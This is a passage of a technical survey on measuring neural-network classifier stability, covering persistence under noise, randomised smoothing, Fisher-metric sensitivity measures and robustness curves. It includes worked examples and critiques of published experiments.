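For classifier A, the exact fractions at the starting values are 0.81 and 0.62. The search then tries the midpoints 1.0 (fraction 0.67), 0.75 (0.72) and 0.875 (0.69). With a precision of 0.01, it stops at 0.875, 4% above the true value.

Sampling makes this search less reliable. With 100 samples, the estimated fraction at σ = 1.0 would be 0.70 or higher about 30% of the time. The algorithm would then either stop there or search only above 1.0, and no later step could correct the mistake. Setting the search precision much finer than the sampling error doesn't help.

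Step 2 also fails to finish if the fraction never falls to γ, as with a classifier whose output is constant. The same could happen for images of one class if a network assigns most of the heavily noisy images to that class.

### When stability falls and then recovers

Bisection assumes that the stable fraction falls steadily as σ grows. Suppose a classifier takes a single number, and the original input is 0. It predicts "car" if the input's absolute value is below 0.05 or between 0.15 and 1.5, and "airplane" otherwise. As σ rises from zero, the stable fraction first drops below 0.7 at a σ of about 0.048, so that is the persistence. The fraction then rises again, because larger noise often moves the input past the narrow airplane bands. At σ = 0.5 it is 0.84, so the algorithm never tests smaller values. The fraction is 0.63 at 1.5, 0.79 at 1.0 and 0.706 at 1.25, so the algorithm returns 1.25,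 about 26 times the true persistence.

Real networks can show similar reversals. Bell and colleagues altered a goldfinch photo so that the image classifier VGG16 labelled it "indigo bunting", then added increasing noise to it. The share of "indigo bunting" predictions fell quickly, and "goldfinch" became the most common label for a short range of σ before other classes replaced it.

A safer procedure is to estimate the fraction on a grid of σ values, starting near zero, and bisect only around the first drop below γ. This takes more model runs and can still miss a dip narrower than the grid spacing.

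### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned stability under noise into a guarantee against every perturbation up to a certain length. Their method builds a smoothed classifier g from an ordinary classifier f. The prediction g(x) is the class that f assigns most often to noisy copies of x. If f gives the top class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B, then g's prediction stays the same within the ℓ2 radius

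R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With two classes this simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The proof for that case asks how much damage a perturbation δ could do. Shifting the input to x + δ also shifts the cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers that give the top class probability p_A around x, the one that gives it the least probability around x + δ has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For that classifier, the probability after the shift is

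Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so the top class keeps its majority within that radius. Since f could be this worst-case classifier, we can't guarantee a larger radius from p_A alone.

The formula also converts persistence into a certified radius. If an input has 0.7-persistence σ* and the smoothed classifier uses noise of that size, then p_A is 0.7 and the radius is 0.52σ*. For classifier A this gives 0.52 × 0.84 ≈ 0.44, the true distance to the boundary. For linear classifiers, f and g make the same predictions, so the certified radius applies to both.

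The guarantee generally covers only g. Suppose f labels x "car" but labels everything in a tiny ball of radius 0.001, centred 0.01 from x, "airplane". In a high-dimensional input space, random noise almost never lands in the ball, so p_A and the certified radius R hardly change. At the centre of the ball, g still returns "car" because nearly all the noisy copies fall outside it. But f returns "airplane" there, even though the point is well within R of x. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy g, which means running f on many noisy copies of the input for each prediction.

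The probabilities must also be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, allowing a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. Certifying one ImageNet photo took 110 seconds. The sample size also limits the certified radius, which is only about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label.

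A network trained only on clean images may not recognise noisy ones, so f was trained on noisy images. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed ImageNet classifier was 67% accurate, and 49% of its predictions were both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 44%, but 12% of predictions were correct and certified to a radius of 3.

### Natural and adversarial images

Bell and colleagues used persistence to compare natural images with adversarial examples. Their first experiment used a small fully connected network trained on MNIST digits. They attacked 200 images toward each of the nine wrong digits and computed the 0.7-persistence of the 1,800 resulting images and of 1,800 natural images. The adversarial images tended to have much lower persistence.

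They then repeated the comparison on 14 networks of different sizes, using 300 natural and 300 adversarial images for each. The table gives average results for five of these networks. "Distortion" is the attack's ℓ2 length divided by √784, which puts it on the same per-pixel scale as σ. Regularisation is a training penalty on large weights.

| Network | Accuracy | Distortion | Persistence, natural | Persistence, adversarial |
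| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One layer, weak regularisation | 92.1% | 0.123 | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| One layer, strong regularisation | 86.9% | 0.278 | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 97.6% | 0.087 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 4 channels | 97.4% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.027 |
| Convolutional, 512 channels | 99.2% | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.093 |

In the largest convolutional network, natural images are more than eight times as persistent as adversarial ones. In the one-layer networks, adversarial images are more persistent. Bell and colleagues explain that an attack on a one-layer network has to change the image so much that the altered image is often very stable in its new class.

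Low persistence in an adversarial image isn't surprising by itself. An attack that stops soon after it succeeds leaves the image close to the boundary, where persistence is low even if the boundary is perfectly flat.

Bell and colleagues used six attack methods to alter goldfinch photos from ImageNet, targeting 28 other classes. On the AlexNet classifier, the average persistence was 0.0155 for natural photos and 0.0049 for adversarial ones. On VGG16, the averages were 0.0146 and 0.0011.

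These numbers are oddly small. The average distortion on VGG16 was 0.0154, so a natural persistence of 0.0146 would mean that random noise about as long as a deliberate attack changes the label 30% of the time. At a flat boundary, the noise would have to be several hundred times as long as the attack. The figures may be variances. The dissertation that includes this work, Bell (2024), *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, has an appendix with a second version of the bisection algorithm, which searches over the variance and returns it. A variance of 0.0146 is a standard deviation of 0.12. In that case, natural photos would still be more persistent on VGG16, but by a factor of about 4 instead of 13.

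### What persistence adds to distance

Inputs at the same distance from the boundary can have very different persistence. The table gives the 0.7-persistence of an input in 784 dimensions whose nearest boundary point is always at distance d.

| Region with the original prediction | Persistence |
| --- | --- |
| Everything except a thin spike | No limit |
| One side of a flat boundary | 1.91d |
| A ball of radius d centred on the input | 0.035d |

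The ratio of persistence to distance therefore roughly indicates how other classes are arranged around the input. A ratio well above 1.91 suggests that the nearest other class occupies only a narrow region, while a ratio well below 1.91 suggests that other classes surround the input on many sides.

The 512-channel MNIST network is an example of the second case. Its average attack length was 0.10 × 28 = 2.8. A flat boundary at that distance would give a persistence of 5.3, but the measured average was 0.79. The number of rival classes explains part of the gap, since nine flat boundaries at distance 2.8, all at right angles to one another, would give a persistence of about 1.6. The rest could come from curvature or from attacks that missed a much closer boundary point, and the averages alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

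To look at curvature more directly, Bell and colleagues measured 0.7-persistence at points along the straight line from a goldfinch photo to an adversarial version that VGG16 labelled "indigo bunting". Persistence dropped sharply where the line crossed the boundary. If the boundary were flat, points at equal distances on either side would be equally persistent. Bell and colleagues therefore infer that the boundary curves in favour of the natural class, with the adversarial image in something like a cone. Images just inside and just outside a narrow cone are both surrounded mostly by goldfinch territory.

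The inference is plausible, but the definition of persistence complicates it. Very close to any smooth boundary, the boundary is effectively flat at some noise levels, and the prediction survives only about half the time. True 0.7-persistence must therefore approach zero on both sides of the boundary. A drop on only one side more likely reflects larger noise levels, at which the goldfinch side has recovered. The bisection can skip the initial dip, as it did in the single-input example. The curve would then still be evidence of a narrow adversarial region, but not an accurate plot of persistence as defined.

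### The angle at which a path crosses the boundary

Bell and colleagues also measured the angle between the boundary and the straight line joining two MNIST images. They bisected along the line to find where it crosses the boundary. They then drew 5,000 points very close to that crossing (σ = 10⁻⁶), attacked each one to push it across the boundary, and bisected again to find where each attack crossed. These new crossings lie on a small patch of the boundary, and the direction in which they vary least, found by singular value decomposition, is approximately perpendicular to that patch.

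Lines between two natural test images crossed the boundary obliquely. Lines from a natural image to an adversarial one also crossed it obliquely, but tended to be closer to perpendicular. Distance measured along an oblique line overstates how far the image is from the boundary. If a line meets a flat boundary at 30 degrees, the nearest boundary point is half as far away as the crossing point.

Bell and colleagues suggest that oblique boundaries may contribute to adversarial vulnerability, but the measured angles need to be compared with a baseline, because high dimension produces shallow angles even when the boundary has no unusual shape. In 784 dimensions, a line in a random direction typically meets a flat surface at about 2 degrees. This baseline isn't exact for digit images, because the differences between them aren't random directions. Attacks cross the boundary more directly, as expected,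 since the shortest path to a smooth boundary always meets it at a right angle.

Measuring curvature requires comparing the boundary's direction at several points, so an angle at one point doesn't measure it either. In the dissertation, Bell combines the two methods by plotting the stable fraction at many noise levels along the line from a 4 to a 6, with the crossing angles below. He reports sharp curvature and shallow angles, especially when the 6 is adversarial, and conjectures that sharp corners in the boundary lead to adversarial examples. He proposes testing this on artificial wedges with known corners, which would also show whether persistence detects such corners reliably.

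### Probabilistic robustness in 2025 and 2026

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a prediction stays correct under a given amount of noise, whereas persistence measures the amount of noise for a chosen probability. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) surveys methods for estimating and improving probabilistic robustness, and discusses the difficulty of turning a result for one model into a safety claim about the system that uses it.

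The name is ambiguous. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out that the randomness can also come from drawing the inputs, each of which either passes or fails a robustness test. A score of 95% could therefore mean either that 5% of inputs fail the test or that 5% of the perturbations around one input change its label.

*PRBench* compares 229 models trained in different ways. The table gives its results for one network design on CIFAR-10. For the noise columns, every pixel value changes by a random amount up to the stated limit, and the percentages cover only images that the model classifies correctly without noise.

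| Training | Accuracy without noise | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

With noise up to 0.03, all three models score so highly that the measure hardly distinguishes them, but at 0.12 their scores are far apart. Persistence avoids this problem by measuring the noise level at which each prediction becomes unstable. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes robustness curves for comparing robustness within and between datasets. The underlying measure needs only black-box access and estimates an upper limit on a network's mean squared error for a given perturbation of its inputs.

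Adversarial training gives the best results under both noise and attack, but it lowers accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* proposes an intermediate approach, which trains a network to withstand most perturbations rather than all of them. In *PRBench*'s tests on the same network design, this method scored 68.3% with noise up to 0.12, slightly below ordinary noise training.

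The result also depends on the type of noise. At a nominal size of 0.12, the ordinarily trained network kept 47% of its correct predictions under uniform noise but only 31% under Gaussian noise. Evaluators rarely know which noise distribution will occur in deployment, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, 2025) search for the one that gives the lowest score. They represent it as a mixture of Gaussians, train a small network to choose the mixture's parameters, and keep every perturbation within an ℓ∞ radius.

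For one CIFAR-10 classifier and a radius of 16/255, the score was 97.2% under uniform noise, 95.3% under Gaussian noise, 76.3% under the learned noise and 0% under AutoAttack. This order follows from the definitions, because the least favourable distribution in a set can't give a higher score than any other member, and no distribution can lower the score further than the worst single perturbation. If the set includes distributions that always produce the same perturbation for a given input, the search becomes an ordinary attack.

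The learned score is an upper bound on the true minimum, because the search may not find the worst distribution. Wang and colleagues prove that letting the noise depend on the input cannot raise the minimum. But in their experiments with seven-part mixtures, input-independent noise gave a score of 73.3% and input-dependent noise gave 84.2%, so the second search must have stopped well above its minimum. An evaluator who uses the method as a conservative estimate should try several kinds of mixture and keep the lowest score.

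## Computing how fast the output changes

Measuring minimal distortion or persistence requires a search, either with attacks or with many noisy copies of the input. With white-box access, an evaluator can instead differentiate the model at the input. This takes about one backward pass per class and gives the rate at which the output changes, so a larger number means less stability.

### The Jacobian norm

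The Jacobian norm is the square root of the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) compute it from the derivatives of the class probabilities rather than the logits. If a logistic classifier gives the first class a probability of p, the gradients of its two probabilities are p(1 − p)w and −p(1 − p)w. The Jacobian norm is then √2 p(1 − p)‖w‖, which at x₀ is 0.64 for classifier A and 0.064 for B.

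This norm measures how much the output changes under random noise, rather than under a change in the worst direction. Adding Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation σ to the input changes the probabilities by an average squared distance of about σ²‖J‖².

Novak and colleagues trained thousands of fully connected image classifiers to perfect or near-perfect training accuracy. On every dataset they tried, networks with a lower Jacobian norm at the test images tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. The norm of the logits' Jacobian predicted test performance less well.

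The norm of the probabilities' Jacobian depends heavily on the model's confidence. Let P be the probability of the correct class. Novak and colleagues show that if all the logits have gradients of similar length, the length of P's gradient is roughly proportional to P(1 − P). With ten classes, the ratio of the two can vary by only about a third. P(1 − P) is largest at P = 0.5 and close to zero when the model is nearly certain, whether it is right or wrong. Accordingly, some misclassified images in their experiments had Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified images. A low norm can therefore come from logits that hardly change, or from logits that change quickly but have already pushed one probability close to 1.

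### Dependence on input units

The Jacobian norm also depends on the units of the input. Suppose classifier A reads pixel values from 0 to 1. If an engineer stores the same images with values from 0 to 255 and divides the weights by 255 to compensate, every prediction stays the same, but the Jacobian norm falls from 0.64 to 0.0025.

Minimal distortion also depends on the input units, so the distance of 0.44 becomes 112 when the units change. This is a small problem for images, because all the inputs share a unit that the evaluator can report. Medical records are harder because their inputs have different units. A Jacobian norm over age and blood pressure adds squared rates per year to squared rates per millimetre of mercury, and recording age in months would divide the age term by 144.

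The problem is worse for perturbations to a network's weights. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the function unchanged but changes the derivatives with respect to both sets of weights. Nothing outside the network determines which version has the right scale.

### The Fisher metric

One solution is to measure the length of a perturbation by how much it changes the output probabilities. Let g_k be the gradient of log p_k with respect to the input. The KL divergence between the original and perturbed probabilities is

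KL = −Σ_k p_k [log p_k(x + δ) − log p_k(x)]

For a small δ, the bracket is about g_k·δ + ½δᵀH_kδ, where H_k is the matrix of second derivatives of log p_k. Since p_k g_k is the gradient of p_k, and the probabilities always sum to 1,

Σ_k p_k g_k = 0

The first-order terms therefore cancel. For the second-order terms, p_k H_k equals the second derivatives of p_k minus p_k g_k g_kᵀ. The second derivatives of the probabilities also sum to zero, which leaves

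KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, where G = Σ_k p_k g_k g_kᵀ

G is the Fisher metric, and √(δᵀGδ) is the Fisher length of δ. Statisticians normally compute this matrix for a model's parameters, but *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2018) treats the input as the parameter and derives the same formula.

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives another interpretation of G, as the covariance matrix of a logit's gradient when the class is drawn at random from the model's own probabilities. G is small if all the logits change by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, or if one class has nearly all the probability.

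The Fisher length of a perturbation depends on only a few of its components. Because the weighted gradients sum to zero, at most K − 1 of them are independent, where K is the number of classes. The rank of G therefore can't exceed K − 1, a bound that *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* (2024) also gives. For MNIST, we can choose 784 perpendicular directions so that at least 775 have a Fisher length of zero. Random noise usually still has a non-zero length because part of it lies along the other directions.

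In *Model-centric Data Manifold*, Grementieri and Fioresi (2021) call the directions of zero length "noise directions". When they moved MNIST images along these directions, the images soon became meaningless to humans, but the network still classified them with high confidence.

### The largest eigenvalue

The perturbation of ℓ2 length ε with the greatest Fisher length points along the eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue, λ. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* that this perturbation changes the output by a KL divergence of about ε²λ/2. The eigenvalue is therefore a worst-case rate of change, whereas the Jacobian norm is an average.

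For a logistic classifier, G is p(1 − p)wwᵀ, so λ = p(1 − p)‖w‖². This gives 0.09 × 25 = 2.25 for A and 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.0225 for B. A's λ is 100 times B's, rather than 10 times, because λ describes a squared length.

The approximation gets worse as the perturbation grows. For A, a perturbation of length 0.1 toward the boundary gives a true divergence of 0.0129, and the estimate is 0.0113. At the boundary, which is 0.44 from A, the true divergence is 0.37 and the estimate is 0.22.

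λ can be computed without building G, which has 3,072 rows and columns for a CIFAR-10 image. If L is the matrix with columns √p_k g_k, then G = LLᵀ, and the much smaller K-by-K matrix LᵀL has the same non-zero eigenvalues. Zhao and colleagues instead start from a random vector and repeatedly multiply it by G, using only the class gradients. This took 48 seconds for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and sampling about a fifth as many classes at each step cut the time to 3 seconds.

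An eigenvector defines a line but not which way to move along it. Moving one way lowers the predicted class's probability and moving the other way may raise it, but the estimated divergence is the same for both. To build an attack from the eigenvector, Zhao and colleagues choose the direction that increases the loss. Wei and colleagues use the eigenvector to generate examples for adversarial training, but their algorithm has no step for choosing the direction, so some of their perturbations could make the correct prediction more confident.

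Zhang and colleagues propose λ, averaged over inputs, as a robustness measure. When they trained a ResNet18 image classifier on examples from the CW attack, the average fell from 2.38 to 0.82 and the attack's success rate fell from 94% to 30%. They also compared four networks on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Average λ | CW attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 54.6% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 23.0% |
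| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 39.4% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 14.3% |

The most and least robust networks are the same in both columns, but the two in the middle are ordered differently. Four networks are too few to establish a correlation. On ResNet18, the measure took almost three times as long to compute as the attack.

Zhang and colleagues also bound λ from the architecture alone, by multiplying bounds for the individual layers. This ranks VGG16 second from the bottom, although it was the most robust network in the measurements. They also incorrectly state that λ is at most the largest p_k(1 − p_k) times the squared spectral norm of the logits' Jacobian. If the two logits are w·x and −w·x, this bound is 2p(1 − p)‖w‖², but λ is actually 4p(1 − p)‖w‖². Doubling the bound corrects the error.

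For black-box models, the estimate of λ is the largest result from changing the input slightly in random directions. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost never close to the top eigenvector. The estimates were about 230 times too low on CIFAR-100 and 1,060 times too low on medical images, so they can't replace λ.

The eigenvalue has two more general weaknesses:

- **It still depends on units.** The Fisher length of a particular perturbation doesn't change with the units, but λ compares perturbations of equal ℓ2 length. Rescaling the pixels from 0–1 to 0–255 divides λ by 65,025.
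- **Confidence can hide a nearby boundary.** Suppose we multiply A's weights and constant by ten. The boundary stays 0.44 away, but the probability at x₀ rises so close to 1 that λ falls from 2.25 to 0.0000007. Zhang and colleagues interpret a small value at a confident prediction as a sign of a stable region, which would be wrong here.

### From local influence to FI

The influence measure (FI) removes the dependence on units. It descends from local influence, a method R. Dennis Cook introduced in 1986 for checking statistical models. Suppose a medical study relies on a regression. Cook's method gives each patient a weight, changes the weights slightly, and plots a quantity of interest, f, as a surface above the possible weights. The curvature of that surface shows which small changes affect f most.

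Zhu, Ibrahim and colleagues (2007), in *Perturbation selection and influence measures in local influence analysis*, describe a flaw in this approach. Multiplying f by a constant can change the conclusions if f has a non-zero slope at the starting point, because the curvature formula mixes first and second derivatives. Cook's method also gives no natural way to decide when two perturbations are the same size. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure a perturbation's size by its Fisher length, and define FI in a given direction as the squared change in f per squared unit of that length.

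Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, adapted FI to classifiers. The perturbation ω can change the input, the network's weights or both. As ω varies, so do the class probabilities, and the set of probability distributions that the model can reach in this way is the perturbation manifold. The distance S between two points on it is the Fisher length of the path between them, added up in small steps. FI is then

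FI = max lim [f(ω(t)) − f(ω(0))]² / S(ω(t), ω(0))²

where the limit takes t to zero and the maximum is over all smooth paths that start at the unperturbed model. Shu and Zhu use f = −log P(c), the cross-entropy loss for a class c, which is either the true class or the predicted one.

For a very short path in direction h, the change in f is proportional to ∇f·h, and the squared distance is proportional to hᵀGh. The definition therefore becomes

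FI = max_h (∇f·h)² / (hᵀGh) = ∇fᵀG†∇f

G† is the pseudoinverse of G, which inverts G in directions with non-zero Fisher length and discards the rest. Discarding them loses nothing, because f has zero slope along them too. Zhu and colleagues used the ordinary inverse, which doesn't exist when there are more inputs than classes. In the remaining directions, Shu and Zhu choose new coordinates in which G is the identity matrix. The best direction then points along the gradient of f, and FI is the squared length of that gradient.

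The calculation for one image has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient g_k of each class's log-probability.
2. Form the matrix L with columns √p_k g_k, so that G = LLᵀ.
3. Find the singular values of L and their directions in input space, and discard any singular value that is zero.
4. Project ∇f onto each remaining direction, divide by the singular value, square the results and add them up.

Rounding errors can affect step 3. Shu and Zhu say that the rank of G is at most K, but it is at most K − 1, so one of the K singular values is always zero in exact arithmetic. Rounding can make it slightly positive, and a program that keeps it will add 1 to the score, turning 0.11 into 1.11, for example. The smallest scores that Shu and Zhu report are around 0.0001, so their program must have discarded it. Other singular values can also be close to zero in a trained network, and Grementieri and Fioresi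 warn that this makes the rank of G very hard to determine numerically.

FI is invariant under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. Let φ be the new coordinates and Ψ the matrix of derivatives of ω with respect to φ. A direction u in the new coordinates corresponds to h = Ψu in the old ones. The gradient becomes Ψᵀ∇f and the metric becomes ΨᵀGΨ, so the ratio is

(∇f·Ψu)² / (uᵀΨᵀGΨu) = (∇f·h)² / (hᵀGh)

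Each direction has the same ratio in both coordinate systems, so the maximum is also the same. Switching the pixels to a 0–255 scale, or the ages to months, does not change FI.

### What invariance removes

A measure that doesn't depend on the input's units can't distinguish classifier A from classifier B at x₀, even though a perturbation one tenth as long as the one needed to change B's prediction is enough to change A's. B's logit is 0.5 times an input coordinate, plus a constant. If we measure that coordinate in units ten times as large, the slope becomes 5, the same as A's.

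The same problem affects deep networks with many classes. Neither Shu and Zhu nor Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Breach in the Shield*, who extend FI to language models, mention the following limit, but it follows from the definition in a few lines. Choose any direction h and let a_k = g_k·h be the rate at which log p_k changes along it. Since f is −log P(c), the ratio that FI maximises is

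a_c² / Σ_k p_k a_k²

The weighted gradients sum to zero, so p_c a_c = −Σ_{k≠c} p_k a_k. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

p_c² a_c² ≤ (1 − p_c) Σ_{k≠c} p_k a_k²

The denominator of the ratio is p_c a_c² plus the last sum, so it is at least p_c a_c² + p_c² a_c²/(1 − p_c), which simplifies to p_c a_c²/(1 − p_c). Dividing a_c² by this gives

FI ≤ (1 − P(c)) / P(c)

FI reaches this ceiling if some perturbation lowers P(c) while keeping the other classes' probabilities in the same proportions to one another. Such a perturbation always exists if the class gradients span K − 1 dimensions, which they generally do for a whole image because it has far more inputs than there are classes. FI then depends only on P(c). It equals e^f − 1, where f is the loss, so ranking images by FI is the same as ranking them by loss.

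The table compares the measures for the two logistic classifiers at x₀, where P is 0.9.

| Measure | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal distortion | 0.44 | 4.39 |
| Jacobian norm of the probabilities | 0.64 | 0.064 |
| Length of the loss gradient | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Largest eigenvalue of G | 2.25 | 0.0225 |
| FI | 0.11 | 0.11 |

FI can fall below the ceiling for smaller perturbations. A single grey pixel provides only one direction, so its FI is a_c² / Σ_k p_k a_k². Take three classes with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. A pixel that raises the probabilities of both unlikely classes equally and lowers that of the first has an FI of 0.11, which is the ceiling. A pixel that affects only the logit of one unlikely class has an FI of 0.053, and one that raises one unlikely class's logit and lowers the other's by the same amount has an FI of zero.

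These scores differ between pixels, but they don't reflect how strongly each pixel affects the output. If one pixel changes every log-probability a thousand times as fast as another, in the same proportions, both have the same FI. With only two classes, every pixel that has any effect gets the maximum score, and a map of the scores would be uniform.

### The case for invariance

Shu and Zhu argue that sensitivity measures can mislead if they aren't invariant to changes of scale. For example, if someone perturbs an image and a network's weights together, the image's apparent importance depends on the scale of its pixel values. They see no uniform rule for choosing the scales, since keeping the original scales and rescaling to unit norm both have advantages.

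Dai and colleagues add that a change of coordinates can change other measures even though the model's function stays the same, which may weaken those measures' correlation with the damage perturbations do. Zhao and colleagues value the Fisher metric because it depends only on the output distribution, not on irrelevant differences such as network structure. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) makes a similar case for gradients with respect to weights. The squared Fisher-normalised gradient is Rao's score statistic, a classical quantity that gives more equal weight to parameters whose gradients are typically small.

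These arguments are strong for weights, whose scales are often arbitrary, but even for weights, FI doesn't provide the comparison Shu and Zhu want. The ceiling depends only on P(c), so perturbing the whole image and perturbing all the weights generally give the same score.

The argument for full invariance is weaker for inputs, because the size of an input perturbation has a meaning outside the model. For example, a camera's noise has the same strength in units of brightness whichever classifier processes the photo. A stability measure should show whether noise of that strength matters, but FI doesn't.

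An evaluator can remove the dependence on units without this loss by dividing each input by the standard deviation of its expected noise before computing the Jacobian norm or λ. Changing the units multiplies an input and its noise by the same factor, so the result stays the same. If the noise were equal for both, A would still be ten times as steep as B. Unlike FI, this method requires an estimate of the noise.

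### Experiments on ResNet50 and DenseNet121

Shu and Zhu tested FI on the image classifiers ResNet50 and DenseNet121, which they trained on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The ceiling changes how we interpret their results.

Shu and Zhu used FI to find outliers among the training images. The images with the highest scores for their true class were mostly hard even for people to recognise. To test this systematically, they created outliers by overlaying two MNIST digits and labelling the result as one of the two at random. They added 2,700 of these to 54,000 ordinary training images, trained the networks further, and ranked the images by FI and by a Jacobian norm. They defined this norm as the length of the loss gradient, which differs from the probability-based norm of Novak and colleagues.

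The two measures had almost identical ROC curves, which plot the share of outliers found against the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged. FI had clearly better precision, the share of flagged images that are outliers. Precision matters more here because outliers made up less than 5% of the images.

If FI reaches its ceiling, this experiment compared the loss with the length of its gradient. An image has a high loss when the network gives its label a very low probability, and FI grows without limit as P(c) approaches zero. In a logistic classifier, the gradient's length is (1 − P(c))‖w‖, which levels off. FI could therefore separate the most suspicious images better without measuring their stability. Shu and Zhu didn't test the loss itself, which takes much less computation because it requires no gradients.

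They also found that DenseNet121 mostly had lower scores than ResNet50, both for perturbations to the image and for perturbations to all the weights, and that the two patterns were "quite similar". They concluded that DenseNet121 is generally less sensitive. But the ceiling is the same for both kinds of perturbation, so the derivation implies similar patterns even if a network's sensitivity to input changes is unrelated to its sensitivity to weight changes. The lower scores would mean only that DenseNet121 gave the labels higher probabilities.

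Shu and Zhu also found stable patterns across the layers of each network, and took this as a sign that neither architecture needed to be changed. But most networks would probably have passed this check, because a layer's score can't exceed the whole network's, and a layer with thousands of weights has more than enough directions to reach the same limit.

By contrast, DenseNet121 was the least robust of four networks according to the λ values of Zhang and colleagues. They tested ResNet18 rather than ResNet50 and apparently used adversarial training, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, the results show that two measures built from the same matrix G can lead to opposite conclusions about an architecture.

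Shu and Zhu also report percentiles of FI for the predicted class on the CIFAR-10 test images. The table adds 1/(1 + FI), the probability at which each score would equal the ceiling.

| Percentile of FI | ResNet50, FI | Probability | DenseNet121, FI | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85th | 0.160 | 0.86 | 0.025 | 0.98 |
| 90th | 0.343 | 0.74 | 0.097 | 0.91 |
| 95th | 0.678 | 0.60 | 0.352 | 0.74 |
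| 98th | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.755 | 0.57 |
| 99th | 1.215 | 0.45 | 0.951 | 0.51 |
| Highest | 3.579 | 0.22 | 2.215 | 0.31 |

These probabilities are believable for classifiers with test accuracies of 88.7% and 91.2%. ResNet50's 98th percentile FI of 0.999 corresponds to a probability of 0.50, so the predicted class would have a probability below 0.50 for only about 2% of its test images. With ten classes, the predicted class must have a probability of at least 0.1, so FI can be at most 9, and the highest score is well below that.

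This agreement is consistent with the derivation but doesn't prove that the scores reached the ceiling. If they fell short, the actual probabilities would be lower than those in the table. The direct test is to plot FI against (1 − P(c))/P(c) for the same images and see whether the points fall on a straight line.

Scores were higher on test images than on training images. ResNet50's 99th percentile was 0.316 on training images and 1.215 on test images, and DenseNet121's was 0.099 and 0.951. Shu and Zhu recommend choosing a network whose scores are low and similar on both sets. At the ceiling, this means choosing a network that is confident on both, so an overconfident network would do well.

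In the last experiment, Shu and Zhu mapped FI across the pixels of individual images, where it depends on more than confidence. They computed scores for single pixels and for squares 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide. High scores were mainly in or around the object, and these areas grew with the squares. Some growth is inevitable, because a larger square allows every perturbation that a smaller one inside it does, so its score can't be lower. With ten classes, reaching the ceiling takes at most nine independent directions, and a 3-by-3 square of grey pixels already has nine inputs. The maps should therefore become more uniform as the squares grow, whatever the network has learned.

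Shu and Zhu tested the single-pixel maps on one MNIST image and one CIFAR-10 image that ResNet50 classified correctly. Slightly changing the highest-scoring pixel in each image changed the prediction significantly, which shows that a high-scoring pixel can be a good target for an attack. But they chose images that already had a high overall FI, and they report no comparison with random pixels or with the pixels with the largest gradients. The gradient comparison would be more important, because a pixel's FI doesn't depend on the strength of its effect.

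## Turning scores for single inputs into a score for the model

Minimal distortion, persistence and the rates of change in the previous section all apply to one input at a time. To compare models, an evaluator has to combine the scores of many inputs, and the method they choose can affect which model looks more stable.

Suppose two classifiers, C and D, label the same ten test images correctly. For C, the minimal distortion is 0.1 on two images and 1.0 on the other eight. For D, it is 0.4 on all ten.

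| Summary | C | D | More stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.82 | 0.40 | C |
| 10th percentile | 0.1 | 0.4 | D |
| Share above 0.3 | 80% | 100% | D |
| Share above 0.5 | 80% | 0% | C |

The mean score is the average length of perturbation that an attacker would need, but a few very robust inputs can raise it without making the fragile ones safer. A low percentile shows how fragile the weakest inputs are, but it is a noisy estimate because it depends on few inputs. The share of inputs that score above a threshold is the right summary when the size of the perturbations is known, but otherwise the threshold is arbitrary.

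### Robustness curves

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed replacing the single threshold with a curve that gives, for each distance ε, the share of inputs that have a misclassified point within ε. The curve determines every summary in the table. The share above a threshold is one minus the curve's height at that threshold, the 10th percentile is the ε at which the curve reaches 10%, and the mean is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 100%.

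When two classifiers' curves cross, their ranking depends on the threshold. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) prove that for any two sets of thresholds with no member in common, there are two classifiers and a data distribution such that one classifier is more robust at every threshold in the first set and the other is more robust at every threshold in the second.

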